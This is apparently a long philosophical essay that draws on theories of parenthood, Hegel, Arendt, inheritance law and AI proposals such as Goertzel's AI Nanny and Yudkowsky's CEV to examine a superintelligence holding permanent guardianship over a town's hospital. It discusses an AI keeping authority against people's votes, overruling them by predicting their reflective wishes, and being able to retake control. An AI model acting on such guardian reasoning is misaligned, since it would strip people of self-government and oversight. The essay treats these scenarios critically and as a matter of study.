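In the Amsterdam study, a hint damaged children's confidence about as much as the answer did, while in the Turkish study, hints largely protected what students could do afterwards. The studies differ in age, task and length, so these results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that help can preserve a skill without preserving people's belief that they have it. The town's surgeons might stay quite capable under a superintelligence that taught them well, and still vote against taking back the hospital because they doubted themselves.

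### From parents to a superintelligence

Of the harms of overparenting, lost practice at managing alone carries over most easily to superintelligent care. It can happen to adults as well as children, and the helper need not be a parent. A more capable helper, even a kind one, makes it worse because people have to manage alone less often.

People are less likely to take a superintelligence's help as a sign that they can't cope. In the Dutch experiments, a researcher singled out each child for help, apparently on the basis of that child's own answers. A superintelligence would help everybody, so no one could infer anything about a particular person from its help. Few people feel stupid because a calculator multiplies faster than they do. Sierksma and Brummelman ask whether help would be less threatening if the whole class got it, or if the children had requested it, but nobody has tested either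 possibility.

The message would also be partly true. More patients do die when the town runs its hospital, whereas the Dutch children were chosen for help at random. The townspeople should worry that they might draw a wider conclusion than the facts support. In the third Dutch experiment, children who were given the answer to a puzzle thought less of their abilities in general, once the analysis adjusted for how able they had felt beforehand. Adults who are truthfully told every year that a machine is better than they are at surgery might similarly come to think that it is better at deciding what they want.

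Other findings carry over only if the wards will one day live on their own. The worry in the 1990 handbook was about what would happen when children left home, and several of the outcomes in McCoy and colleagues' analysis, such as academic adjustment, matter because young adults have to start managing for themselves. A man who never learned to cook is badly off when he leaves home, but if his mother cooks for him until he dies, this does him very little harm. A defender of permanent guardianship can likewise argue that a town doesn't need human surgeons if it will always have a superintelligence.

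The defender is right that the townspeople don't need the skill, but the only reason they don't is that the guardian won't leave, so the argument can't justify making the arrangement permanent. A mother who kept her son at home for life could truthfully say that he had no use for cooking, but people would still ask why she had kept him there.

Self-determination theory supports an objection that doesn't depend on the future, because in that theory autonomy is something people need now. A resident who can't affect how her town works may feel worse this year, whether or not she will ever live without a guardian. But the evidence for this harm is weak. A drop of 0.04 points on a six-point scale would hardly count against 35 lives a year, so a case against the superintelligence that rested on people's moods would fail.

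The harm under a superintelligence also wouldn't necessarily be as small as the harm found in these studies. Howard and colleagues cite a comparison of five questionnaires in which the average score was below the midpoint on every questionnaire and only 2.2 out of 7 on one. The typical student in these studies has parents who interfere occasionally, and she chooses her own friends, meals and bedtime. Hardly anyone in the data has a guardian who decides nearly everything. The harm might grow steeply with that much interference, or people might adapt to it, as some findings from outside the West suggest they might. Studies of ordinary families can't show which, because even the most determined helicopter parents can't supervise their children all the time.

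## Parents age and children take over

By the time a woman is fifty, her parents have usually had no authority over her for about thirty years, though they may still give her advice and lend her money. At sixty she may be paying their bills and driving them to the hospital. A superintelligence wouldn't age, so its relation to a town in its care might never reach these later stages. Whether that counts against such care depends on whether the later stages help to justify parental authority or are just facts about human biology.

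### Two ways a family dissolves

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, in *Philosophy of Right*, describes an ethical and a natural dissolution of the family. The ethical dissolution happens when the children come of age. The law then recognises them as persons who can own property and start families of their own, and their original family becomes secondary. The natural dissolution happens when the parents die, and it leads to inheritance.

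Hegel thinks parents should raise their children to be able to leave the family, a departure he calls its ethical dissolution. He holds that children are "potentially free", so nobody can own them. Like Locke, he limits parents' authority to what their children's upbringing requires. He condemns Roman law because, as he describes it, a son never legally came of age. A father could sell his son, and if the buyer freed him, the son fell back under the father's power. The son became free of his father only after being sold and freed three times. Hegel also compares peoples under patriarchal government to children, since their rulers feed them "from central stores" and don't regard them as adults. He grants women less independence than men, since in his account they come of age mainly in order to marry.

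Children come of age whether or not their parents have died. If medicine kept a couple alive for a thousand years, their daughter would still become an adult at the usual age, though she would inherit their house later. So a guardian's immortality is no reason for it to keep its authority. But death does eventually free children from a father who never lets go of them, whereas the wards of a superintelligence could be free of it only if it released them.

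Hegel says that children long to grow up because they are dissatisfied with themselves and sense that the adult world is superior. He attacks teachers who treat childish things as valuable in themselves and try to make pupils content with their immaturity. A kind superintelligence might do the same to adults by assuring them that they are fine as they are. These adults would also have less to long for than children do, because they could never grow up to be like their guardian and could only want what their ancestors had.

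### Care after authority ends

Parents can still owe their children care long after they lose the right to give them orders. In *The Endless Umbilical Cord*, Rivka Weinberg argues that the duty lasts for the child's whole life, because parents expose a child to life's risks by creating it, and those risks don't end at eighteen. A competent adult usually does better looking after herself, so her parents have less to do. But if she needs money for a kidney transplant, or for food while she looks for work, they should help if they can.

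A father who helps pay for his forty-year-old daughter's transplant doesn't get to choose her surgeon. Similarly, a superintelligence could keep curing the town's sick for centuries while the town ran the hospital. Weinberg suspects that Western culture overvalues independence, and remarks that "being cared for is pretty great". The townspeople may well agree with her, but they can accept the care without giving up their authority.

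Grown children may later look after their parents, and philosophers disagree about why they should. Jane English (1992), in *What Do Grown Children Owe Their Parents?*, rejects the common idea that they are repaying a debt, because debts do not belong in a loving relationship. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Filial Obligation* reports her view that grown children should do for their parents what they would do for friends, and that the duty ends if the affection does. Simon Keller thinks this makes the duty too easy to escape, since people are free to drift away from their friends but not from their parents. He bases the duty on special goods, which a parent can get from almost no one but the child, or a child from almost no one but the parent. On his account, a grown child should provide such a good if the parent needs it and has provided special goods to the child, and if the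 child is able to.

After fifty years of excellent care, the townspeople might feel that they owed the superintelligence something. On Keller's theory they would probably owe it nothing, because it would need nothing that only they could give. On English's theory, what they owed would depend on whether they and the superintelligence had become friends. They would not have a duty to obey it on either theory. Keller denies that filial duty can require someone to follow a particular career or religion, so such a duty is unlikely to require a town to give up its hospital.

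Joseph Kupfer doubts that parents and grown children can ever be friends, a view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports. He argues that parents shape who their children become, and that the children keep habits of deference that prevent full equality. If Kupfer is right, people brought up by a superintelligence might go on consulting it before every vote, even after it had handed the hospital over to them. That might be unhealthy, but they could still decide against its advice, as a woman who always consults her mother can.

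### Why rulers can't educate adults

*The Crisis in Education* (Arendt, 1954) gives a reason to reject any claim by a guardian that its wards' upbringing isn't finished. Children are newcomers and need adults to introduce them to a world that existed before them, but adults already live in that world. Arendt says that anyone who sets out to educate adults "really wants to act as their guardian" and to keep them out of politics.

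Arendt accepts that adults can keep learning until they die, and that someone can teach them without educating them in her sense. A superintelligence could show a fifty-year-old surgeon a new technique without claiming any authority over him. But for Arendt, education "must have a predictable end", which she places at about the end of college in her own society.

Arendt has two objections to the old habit of modelling rulers on parents. First, parents are absolutely superior to small children in a way that no adult is, or ever should be, superior to other adults. Second, parents' superiority is temporary, so the model contradicts itself when people apply it to rulers and subjects, whose relation has no natural end.

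A superintelligence might be an exception to her claim that no such superiority can exist over adults. She could still say that human dignity forbids it, but she doesn't argue for that at any length. Her point about time holds no matter how able the ruler is.

She also distinguishes teachers' qualifications from their authority. Teachers are qualified if they know the world and can teach others about it, but their authority comes from taking responsibility for that world in front of the children, as representatives of all the adults in it. So even "the highest possible qualification" doesn't create authority, which counts against the argument that a superintelligence should rule because it knows most.

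Arendt also worries about adults who plan a new world for their children. However good the plan, it is older than the children and takes away their own chance to begin something. She thinks the world needs such beginnings because mortals made it and it wears out. A superintelligence could perhaps keep the world in perfect repair without young people to renew it, but they would still have lost their chance, and not being needed would be little comfort to them.

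### Taking turns

Unequal treatment by age often seems fairer than unequal treatment by sex or race because everyone ages, while few people change sex or race. The political philosopher Juliana Bidadanure illustrates this in her doctoral thesis with a girl who complains to her father that she isn't allowed to vote. He can reply that he couldn't vote at her age either and that she will be able to when she is older, so the law treats them equally over their whole lives.

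The table below applies this reasoning to authority. It is loosely based on a diagram by the philosopher Larry Temkin that Bidadanure discusses. A person scores +1 for each twenty-year period spent as a guardian, −1 for each period as a ward, and 0 for each period as neither. Ada is Bea's mother, and Carl is the lifelong ward of a superintelligence.

| Years | Ada | Bea | Superintelligence | Carl |
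|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | −1 | Not yet born | +1 | Not yet born |
| 20–40 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 40–60 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 60–80 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 80–100 | Dead | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | +5 | −4 |

Ada and Bea are very unequal between years 20 and 40, but their totals are the same. The gap between Carl and the superintelligence widens in every period. The superintelligence can't give Carl the father's answer, because it was never a ward and Carl will always be one.

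The scoring is a little misleading, because a woman who never had children would end on −1, and hardly anyone would think that unfair to her. The family is fair mainly because everybody spends about twenty years as a ward and is then free. Whether everybody gets a turn as guardian matters much less.

Carl's lifelong wardship may not violate equality. His neighbours are wards too, so no human does worse than any other, and equality may not apply between people and machines. But there could still be other grounds for objecting to it. Cass (2023), in *Relational and Distributive Equality*, considers a society that denies everyone freedom of speech. Its members have equal status in this respect, so an objection to it has to rest on something else, such as each person's interest in living autonomously. Carl also has that interest, even if all his neighbours are wards.

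Cass also argues that later freedom can't make up for a period without any. Suppose we score autonomy from 0 to 5, where 0 means that someone lacks even its basic conditions. One life scores 2 in its first half and 3 in its second, while another scores 5 in one half and 0 in the other. The totals are equal, but the other person spends half their life without autonomy, and the 5 doesn't seem to compensate for that. So a superintelligence that let people live to 150 couldn't justify keeping them as wards until 75 by giving them full autonomy afterwards. Small children also score close to 0, but they would do so whoever was in charge.

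An arrangement can also be seriously wrong even if everyone comes out equal over their whole lives. Cass discusses an example from Bidadanure and the philosopher Dennis McKerlie in which two castes switch places every twenty years, each dominating the other in turn. This is objectionable at every moment, despite the equal totals. Cass thinks parents differ from these masters partly because a child knows she will come to have the same rights as any adult, so their power needn't mark her as inferior. Even then, some powers go too far, such as a Roman father's right to kill his children.

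Cass similarly argues that a doctor's power over patients need not imply more than a particular skill, as long as that power is limited and doctor and patient are otherwise equals. A superintelligence could meet these conditions if it were only the town's doctor, but not if it were the whole town's permanent guardian, and its wards then couldn't look forward to equal rights either.

Unequal totals don't prove that a guardianship is wrong, since some people need a guardian all their lives. But a lifelong guardian has to justify the role by what the ward can't do, because telling the ward "your turn will come" would be false.

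### What a superintelligence would lack

Unlike a human parent, a superintelligence would never have been a human child, would not age or die, and would not later need care from the people it looked after. One way to test whether each difference matters is to imagine a human parent of whom the same was true.

A superintelligence would never have been a child, but that wouldn't entitle it to keep its wards dependent, just as the biblical Adam's lack of a childhood gave him no right to keep his sons at home. Human parents remember being overruled as children, whereas a superintelligence would have to learn what that is like from other people's accounts. It also couldn't serve as an example in the way a mother shows her daughter roughly what she will become. Its wards would need to see other humans running things to know what an adult human could do.

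A mother who stayed thirty forever would have no more right to command her sixty-year-old son than an ordinary mother has. Ageing only makes it harder for the ordinary mother to try. Hegel observes that children gradually grow stronger and leave their parents behind, so in most families power shifts to the children whether or not the parents agree. Power wouldn't shift to humans in this way if they were cared for by a superintelligence that kept improving.

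Death matters in a different way, because it creates vacancies. Charles III had been an adult for more than fifty years when he became king at 73. Growing up gave him charge of his own life, but he couldn't have the throne while his mother held it. The town's hospital is more like the throne, since only one party can have the final say over it. If a superintelligence held every public office and never died, the townspeople could all run their own private lives and still have nothing to take over. What matters morally is that offices become vacant. Death is the usual way this happens, but the queen could have abdicated, and a superintelligence could resign.

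Parents who expect to need care later have a selfish reason to raise their children well. A woman who expects to depend on her daughter at eighty-five will want the daughter to be capable and kind. Cass suggests that masters who knew they would later be servants would behave better for a similar reason. A superintelligence would have no such motive, though if it is benevolent it may not need one. Even rich and healthy parents who never need their children's help must let them go.

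### Institutions that never die

States and churches also outlive their members, and people seldom complain that their government will outlast them. But a state's officials were once children under its authority, and today's children will replace them. A girl whom the state forces to attend school may be the education minister at forty-five. A long-lived government would be much less reassuring if its ministers could come only from one family of immortals.

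A trust that carries out a dead founder's wishes is closer to a permanent guardian, because the people who live under its terms may never get to change them. The common law has long restricted this kind of control through the rule against perpetuities, which *Is the Rule Against Perpetuities Doomed?* traces to the Duke of Norfolk's Case of 1682. Open Casebook gives the classic version, under which an interest in property is void unless it is bound to vest no later than 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the owner created the interest. Roughly, an interest vests when it is settled who gets the property.

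Suppose a widower with one teenage son and no grandchildren dies and leaves his farm to the first grandchild to reach 21. Any grandchild will be born during the son's life or within months of his death, and the law allows for those months. Within 21 years of the son's death, either a grandchild will have inherited or none ever will, so the gift is valid. If the widower had written 40 instead of 21, the gift would be void from the start, because the son could have a baby and die the next year, leaving the farm's ownership unsettled for another 39 years.

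Twenty-one was long the age of majority, so the rule lets an owner's wishes govern roughly until the next generation has grown up. Open Casebook explains that without the rule, owners who died generations ago would prevent living people from using property in ways that suit their own time.

That reason applies to a superintelligence if its designers fixed its values permanently, because people would then be living under the wishes of engineers who had died centuries earlier. It applies less well to a superintelligence that kept its plans up to date. But the rule's 21 years start when a human life ends. If the law used a superintelligence's life instead, the 21 years might never start, and such a guardian would escape the rule.

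Hegel opposes legal devices that keep an estate intact for the sake of a family's splendour, because they put an abstract "house" before the living family. Love, he says, is for "actual living individuals". His objection doesn't depend on anyone's wishes being out of date. Someone might similarly object to a guardian that protected humanity's long-term future by denying every living human a say in it.

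Lawmakers can also abandon such limits. Cronan (2023) reports in *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* that many American states have abolished the rule, and that trusts with no time limit, which can avoid tax indefinitely, are growing rapidly. Cronan compares these trusts with the fee tail, an old form of ownership that kept land within a line of descent. Landholders eventually used a court procedure, the common recovery, to turn the fee tail into ordinary ownership, but the wards of a superintelligence might not have a court that could free them.

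### When a new version takes over

AI models don't last forever either, since companies regularly replace them with new versions. A superintelligence might have dozens of successors within one human lifetime, so its wards would at least not have the same guardian for life.

But when a boy king's regent dies and another takes over, the boy is no nearer to ruling. Replacing version 8 of a superintelligence with version 9 would likewise change the guardian without promoting the ward. In the table, several machines would share the +5, and Carl would still have −4. A new version might correct the old one's mistakes, and people might get to choose between candidates. Like Tocqueville's voters, they would still have a guardian, even if they had chosen it. A new version could also set a stricter standard for when people are ready, and the wards might have to start again.

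### Humans as the parents

People build AI and train it largely on human writing, so perhaps humans are the parents. Families would then seem to offer a precedent for a superintelligence taking charge of an ageing humanity. When an old man can no longer manage his money, his daughter may do it for him, and people generally think well of her.

The daughter's authority depends on her father's decline, though. If he is seventy and as sharp as ever, she has no right to seize his savings, even if she has become a banker and would invest them better. The townspeople wouldn't have declined either, even though their "child" had become more capable than they were.

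If humans are the parents, they may also have duties to AI. Weinberg writes only about people who have children, but her argument might extend to anyone who creates a being that can be harmed and exposes it to risk. Humans might then owe AI systems lasting care, and perhaps eventually independence. But coming of age gives a son authority over his own life, not over his parents or the town they live in.

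Children eventually inherit from their parents, which is why the LessWrong essay refused to cast AI as the child. But human children keep being born, and adults hold the right to run the town in trust for them too, so humanity is unlike a single parent who will die and leave everything to one heir. Hegel objects to family settlements that favour the eldest son by excluding the other children. Similarly, a superintelligence that inherited the hospital and kept it permanently would exclude every child born in the town from then on.

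## Can an end to guardianship be designed in?

A superintelligence that never dies could remain a guardian forever, so its designers would have to plan an end to its guardianship. They could have it give up its authority while people are still far less capable than it is, or have it make people more capable until they no longer need a guardian. Either plan depends on building a superintelligence that will keep to it.

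### A fixed end date

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposes a temporary guardian. It would be a machine about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with worldwide surveillance systems and an enormous force of robots. It would hold off the singularity, a runaway burst of AI progress, until people had worked out how to make it go well. In the meantime, it would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its work. Goertzel chose the name because a nanny "watches over children while they grow up, and then goes away".

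Goertzel's proposed AI nanny would have to hand control of the world to "a more intelligent AI", not to humans, within 200 years. He expects people to know much more by then about what is possible, so they might have a large say in choosing the successor. Still, replacing a child's nanny with a more intelligent one doesn't make the child an adult. A later version of the proposal, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that would hold off the singularity "eternally".

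With a fixed end date, nobody needs to judge whether the wards are ready, and the guardian has a reason to train surgeons long before it leaves. But the designers must choose the date at the start, and they may choose badly. Goertzel calls his figure of 200 years a "somewhat arbitrary number". If people solved the hard problems after 20 years, they would still have to wait another 180. They could launch the nanny again if the problems remained unsolved after 200. Because the nanny would also help to abolish involuntary death, many of the people who waited would at least live to be released.

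Goertzel also considers the possibility that someone notices a fatal flaw soon after launch, when it is too late to undo the mistake, and his whole answer is "Oops." A fixed date stops the guardian from postponing its departure, but it also stops people from correcting an error. The designers could partly avoid this by letting the wards, but not the guardian, move the date. Suppose the town is due to take over the hospital in year 30, and residents can vote to bring the date forward or to postpone it by two years at a time. People who had never run anything might vote for every postponement, so the designers could allow only three. After the third, the town would have authority over the hospital whether it wanted it or not. It could then hire the superintelligence to keep running the hospital, on terms the town could cancel.

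LessWrong's *Nanny AI* lists another possible ending, in which the nanny leaves once certain conditions are met. It also reports an objection to the whole idea from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argue that a safe nanny would be nearly as hard to program as the friendly superintelligence it was supposed to give people time to design.

### Handing over the hospital in stages

The superintelligence could hand over one department at a time instead of leaving on a single day. Suppose that when it runs the hospital, 5 patients a year die avoidably: 1 in the clinics, 2 in emergency care and 2 in surgery. Untrained town staff would lose 6, 14 and 20, a total of 40. After training and a few years in charge, they would lose 2, 4 and 6, a total of 12. The patients are again all adults who voted for local control.

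| Year | The town takes over | Deaths in town-run departments | Deaths under the superintelligence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accounts and staffing | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | Clinics | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | Emergency care | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 6 | | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 7 | Surgery | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 8 | | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 9 | | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 10 | | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Over the ten years 108 patients die, compared with 50 if the superintelligence had kept every department. If it had left on the first day, and deaths had fallen evenly from 40 to 12 a year over the same period, 260 would have died. Leaving in stages therefore prevents 152 deaths compared with a sudden exit, but the town still loses 58 more patients than it would have under the superintelligence, and 7 more every year afterwards.

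A guardian that decided each year whether to continue the handover would probably stop after year 6, because deaths are down to 8 and handing over surgery would add 10 the next year. To prevent this, the handover has to go ahead on schedule by default. Surgery could pass to the town in year 7 unless somebody other than the guardian found more than, say, 10 deaths in the town's departments the year before. Those departments had 6 deaths in year 6, so the town would take over surgery.

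Handing over control in stages can also fail because departments depend on one another. Surgeons who control the operating theatre can't do much with it if the superintelligence still controls the blood supply, the drug budget and the places at the medical school.

The same process can run in the opposite direction. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines a benevolent AI that ends up holding all of humanity under a conservatorship, an American term for this kind of guardianship. People hand over one decision after another because the machine decides better, and they lose the skills they no longer use. Institutions then come to prefer the machine's decisions too. Krook calls the result a "catch-22", in which people can either decide for themselves and do worse or submit to the machine's decisions.

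The town's timetable could fail in this way even if the guardian kept to it, because courts and insurers might come to treat any operation by a human as negligent while the local surgeons were still learning. Krook thinks no reward could make up for losing autonomy, which would settle the matter in the town's favour, but few people would say that 58 deaths don't matter.

### Stages that both sides negotiate

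In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Till Mossakowski and Helena Esther Grass recommend that humans raise an AI and hand decisions over to it in stages. The humans rely on dialogue more than control, and they want the AI to develop its own values rather than merely comply. The two sides negotiate each extension of the AI's authority. Mossakowski and Grass argue that a gradual handover spreads the risk, since the early failures happen while the AI can't do much damage. They expect the parenting to end once the AI has grown up.

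One example is Cade, a system of four interacting agents built on Anthropic's Claude. At first its human operator had to approve everything it did in the outside world. Over about three months it began to send its own emails, write independently and contact people directly. The operator stopped approving actions in advance and instead checked the results against Cade's own stated criteria. Cade also logged seven occasions when its training pulled against its stated positions. It gave way without noticing at the time in six of them and held firm in the other.

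The account comes from Cade and its operator and covers one system for a few months. It suggests that people can hand over authority in this way, but it is weak evidence that doing so is safe when more than email is at stake.

With the roles reversed, the town would help decide which department came next, and the superintelligence would judge the results by the town's criteria. If the town had said it would accept 12 deaths a year in return for running its own hospital, the hospital would pass with 12 deaths, however many of those patients the superintelligence could have saved. Using the town's criteria is the most useful part of the proposal for the town, because a kind guardian's own standard would probably be much stricter.

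But each side in a negotiation needs something to bargain with. Mossakowski and Grass think humans should negotiate with AI partly because they probably can't contain it forever, and it might rebel if they restrained it unjustly. A superintelligence would have no such reason to fear the town, which, unlike a growing child or AI, might never become strong enough to make its guardian end the guardianship.

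They hope that people can use creativity, emotion and surprise to keep a powerful AI interested in cooperating. That might work, but it seems risky to rely on in an operating theatre. Their point about early failures also helps less with surgery, because the first operations are dangerous whenever they happen.

### An outside examiner

If the timetable depends on results, somebody has to check them. The examiners could be doctors from other towns. They could apply the earlier standard of 45 avoidable deaths a year, counting a death as avoidable only if a treatment that the town's doctors offer could have prevented it. The burden of proof would be on anyone who wanted to delay, so the town would pass unless the examiners found that it had failed.

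The town meets that standard before any training, so on the sufficient view the hospital is already the town's by right. The stages would then be a way to save lives during the handover. The town could ask for them, and probably should, but the guardian couldn't insist on them.

Outside examiners are less useful if every other town is also a ward. The examiners would have learned medicine from the same guardian and would get their figures from it. A second superintelligence could check the figures, but if its designers had trained it the same way, it might be just as reluctant to let patients die.

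### What people would want if they had grown up

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the machine itself run the readiness test. He describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, which is roughly what he would want if he knew better, is box B. A superintelligence would work out humanity's volition by predicting what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". It would act where the predictions strongly agreed and otherwise leave people's options open.

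Yudkowsky doesn't intend this arrangement to be permanent. The machine's first task is to find out what arrangement people would want instead, and if they would want none, it shuts itself down. He hopes it will give humanity "a breathing space to grow up". Direct voting would take over once people were knowledgeable and wise enough for their votes to match what they would want on reflection. This needs no separate rule, because the machine follows people's volition throughout, and their votes would then be a better guide to it.

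Suppose that 7,000 of the town's 10,000 adults vote to run the hospital. If the superintelligence predicts that they would still want this after years of further thought, it hands the hospital over, despite the 35 extra deaths. But if it predicts that they would change their minds, it can disregard the vote and treat it as evidence that they haven't grown up yet.

The test compares people with wiser versions of themselves, and those versions may stay wiser however much the people learn. A town that has learned a great deal can still learn more, so its predicted wishes might always differ from its present ones. Yudkowsky requires only that the two be close, but the machine would judge how close they are.

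Yudkowsky is much stricter about humans who do this to one another. He thinks people are bad at predicting what their friends would want on reflection, and too ready to interfere for their friends' own good. So if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky mentions parents and children as an exception that society recognises, and thinks that different precautions apply to superintelligence. A human guardian who followed this advice would have to give way to the townspeople, who have heard the argument and still disagree, but the machine might overrule them.

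They might also never find out why. Yudkowsky guesses that it would harm people if the machine argued with them or even showed them its reasoning, because they might stop working out their own philosophies. He says he would have to keep making his own decisions "so that someday I can grow up and vote". A good teacher might hide the answers for the same reason, but when pupils can't leave until they pass, the teacher usually tells them how they will be marked.

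Yudkowsky would object to the word "guardian", because the machine is meant to carry out people's own wishes, not to be a god above them. That description is fair if the machine predicts those wishes correctly, but otherwise people would be living under somebody else's wishes with no way to prove it. The programmers would also choose how the machine makes its first predictions. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) complained that the theory discounts the politics of the design process.

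### Authority that people can take back

The town could instead keep the power to dismiss the superintelligence, for example by having its authority over the hospital lapse every four years unless a majority renewed it. With 7,000 residents already opposed, it would lapse at the first vote, so this arrangement is closer to employing the superintelligence than to living under a guardian. As a compromise, the town could require two votes a year apart before dismissing it. That would give the superintelligence a year to make its case, much as Mill's passer-by may hold a man back from the damaged bridge for long enough to warn him.

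A right to dismiss the guardian is worth little if people are afraid to use it. A town that has had no human surgeons for thirty years might vote to renew the guardianship every time because it depends on the superintelligence for surgery. The superintelligence would then never have to refuse to step down. The designers could require it to keep a hospital staffed by humans running in the region, so that voters had a real alternative.

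Goertzel gives the nanny a weaker restraint, a strong inhibition against actions that "a strong majority of humans would oppose" if they knew about the actions beforehand. This might protect humanity as a whole, but not necessarily a town of 10,000, whose residents could all object to losing their hospital while billions of people elsewhere didn't mind.

In Yudkowsky's plan, the programmers may switch the machine off but not steer it, and they lose the off switch once they set the machine irrevocably in motion. They might also appoint a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who looks at the predicted future and answers yes or no. Yudkowsky worries about letting people today veto the future, since even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. This is a good reason not to let one generation bind its descendants, but it doesn't justify refusing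 the descendants a veto of their own, because they would be judging the world they lived in.

### Growing up by enhancement

All these devices leave people as they are. The other route is to raise their abilities. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) argues that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people. By posthuman he means having a capacity for health, thought or emotion far beyond what any human can now reach without new technology. He asks only whether the result would be worth having, and sets aside the cost, the risks and the effects on society.

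Someone who changed that much might not survive as the same person. In Bostrom's example, Joe Bloggs may agree that Joseph Haydn had a better life. Turning into Haydn would wipe out Bloggs's memories, goals and personality, so it wouldn't do Bloggs any good. Becoming posthuman needn't be like that. Bostrom thinks the case for survival is strongest if the changes come gradually, add abilities without removing old ones, and leave the person's memories, relationships and many basic desires in place. The person should also choose each step freely and competently.

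Bostrom compares enhancement with growing up. An adult's mind is very different from the mind she had as a baby, but nobody thinks growing up was a misfortune for her. If we count enhancement as the end of a person, we have to count growing up that way too. The comparison seems right about survival, but a baby has no career or marriage that growing up could disrupt. Bostrom accepts that some adults have good reason to decline enhancement. In his example, Mr Bloggs is so devoted to his wife that he would never go against her deepest wishes. If one of those wishes is that he stay human, enhancement might be bad for him overall.

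Requiring that people choose enhancement competently creates a problem for a guardian. If a surgeon isn't competent to run an operating theatre, it is hard to see how she could be competent to choose a different mind, a bigger and perhaps less reversible decision. If she is competent to make that choice, she didn't need the enhancement to come of age. And if the guardian will release only those who accept enhancement, her choice isn't very free.

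Even if every resident survived as the same person, the town might not get what it had asked for, because its enhanced residents might have no interest in running a hospital. Nobody could object if they had lost interest because they understood more. But if the enhancement had simply changed their tastes, the guardian would have got rid of the town's request by changing the people who made it.

Enhancement may also be very hard to do well. The parts of the brain evolved to work together, so strengthening one can unbalance the rest. People with Williams syndrome, which results from a missing piece of chromosome 7, are often fluent talkers who show little fear of strangers, but they struggle with simple problems about shapes. On one explanation, the front of the brain is spared while the back is smaller than usual, so signals from the front dominate. Evolution would probably have already made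 any single helpful change that was easy and had no drawbacks. Someone who altered her own mind in small steps might also fail to notice that her goals were shifting. A superintelligence could enhance people far more safely than they could enhance themselves, but they would then depend on their guardian for the means to outgrow it.

Some people will refuse enhancement, as Mr Bloggs would. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) says that transhumanists, who favour enhancement technologies, want individuals to have broad discretion over which ones they use. Bostrom's later essay assumes that humans and posthumans would have the same moral status. Both points suggest that those who refuse should remain adults. They do on the sufficient view, unless their enhanced neighbours make society too complicated for them, as Wikler feared, but they stay minors on the comparative view.

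Whether the gap can close depends on how fast each side improves. Suppose again that ordinary adults are at 70 and the superintelligence is at 1,000.

- If people's ability doubles every ten years and the superintelligence stays where it is, they overtake it after about 38 years.
- If the superintelligence doubles every twenty years, they overtake it after about 77.
- If both double every ten years, people never catch up, and after forty years the gap has grown from 930 to 14,880.

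If release depends on humans catching up with their guardian, the guardian has to improve more slowly than they do. Goertzel's proposed AI nanny would have a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence. But it would also prevent technologies that threatened its other goals, and it might well treat human enhancement as such a threat.

On the sufficient view, humans don't have to surpass the superintelligence. Doctors whose ability doubled every ten years would reach 300, the level needed to supervise its most complicated treatments, in about 21 years.

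### A guardian that could come back

By either route, the superintelligence might give up control of the hospital and still be able to take it back in an afternoon. Parents stay out of their grown children's lives, but the police would intervene if a father locked up his adult daughter. It is harder to find guardians who could easily take back control and haven't.

New Zealand and Niue may be the best example. Niue, a Pacific island that now has fewer than 2,000 people, became self-governing in 1974, and New Zealand's parliament gave up the power to make laws for it without its consent. New Zealand is still responsible for Niue's defence and sends it aid. It could easily occupy the island but hasn't tried to in more than fifty years. Britain, by contrast, gave Northern Ireland its own parliament in 1921 but kept the power to overrule it, and suspended that parliament in 1972.

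Niue shows that a far stronger guardian can leave and keep helping without taking back control. But New Zealand has little to gain from ruling the island, and its voters, its courts and other countries would object if it tried. There is no historical example of a guardian staying away when nobody could have restrained it. A superintelligence could make its return harder by handing over its machines and records along with its authority. But if it could rebuild them in a week, the town would still depend on its good intentions.

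### Protection without guardianship

Britain took power back in 1972 because people in Northern Ireland were killing one another, and a superintelligence could give the same reason for never releasing humanity. Goertzel bases much of the case for the nanny on the premise that technology lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage. He imagines a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training joining forces with terrorists. If such a group could kill a billion people with a home-made virus, the 35 lives a year at the hospital would be trivial by comparison, and the victims wouldn't have voted to take the risk.

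This is a good reason to stop the group, but stopping it isn't paternalism, because the purpose is to protect other people. Adults already live under laws against murder without being anybody's wards. The superintelligence could keep the power to prevent mass killing and give up its authority over people's own affairs. It could close a laboratory that was making smallpox, but it couldn't stop the town's surgeons from operating on adults who understood and accepted the risks. The nanny's list of duties mixes the two kinds of authority, since preventing dangerous technology protects other people, while abolishing disease is a service that competent adults may turn down for themselves.

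Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence could provide such protection by setting a few background rules that work like laws of nature, simple enough for everyone to learn, and leaving the details of people's lives alone. He also thinks it should need much less agreement to prevent something than to steer people towards a particular future. He decided not to build these ideas in from the start, because they were guesses and might be hard to remove later.

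The limits of protection are hard to define. A careless hospital can start an epidemic in the next town, and doctors who overuse antibiotics breed bacteria that threaten everyone. Nearly everything people do affects somebody else, so a protector could gradually take back control of the hospital by intervening in one hazard after another. Yudkowsky mentions *With Folded Hands*, a science-fiction story in which robots protect people from pain and danger and leave them no liberty.

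The designers could limit this by allowing the superintelligence to step in only when the harm is grave, no milder measure would work, and the people at risk haven't accepted the risk or can't, such as children. It could then isolate an infected hospital ward until the outbreak was over, but it couldn't appoint the surgeons.

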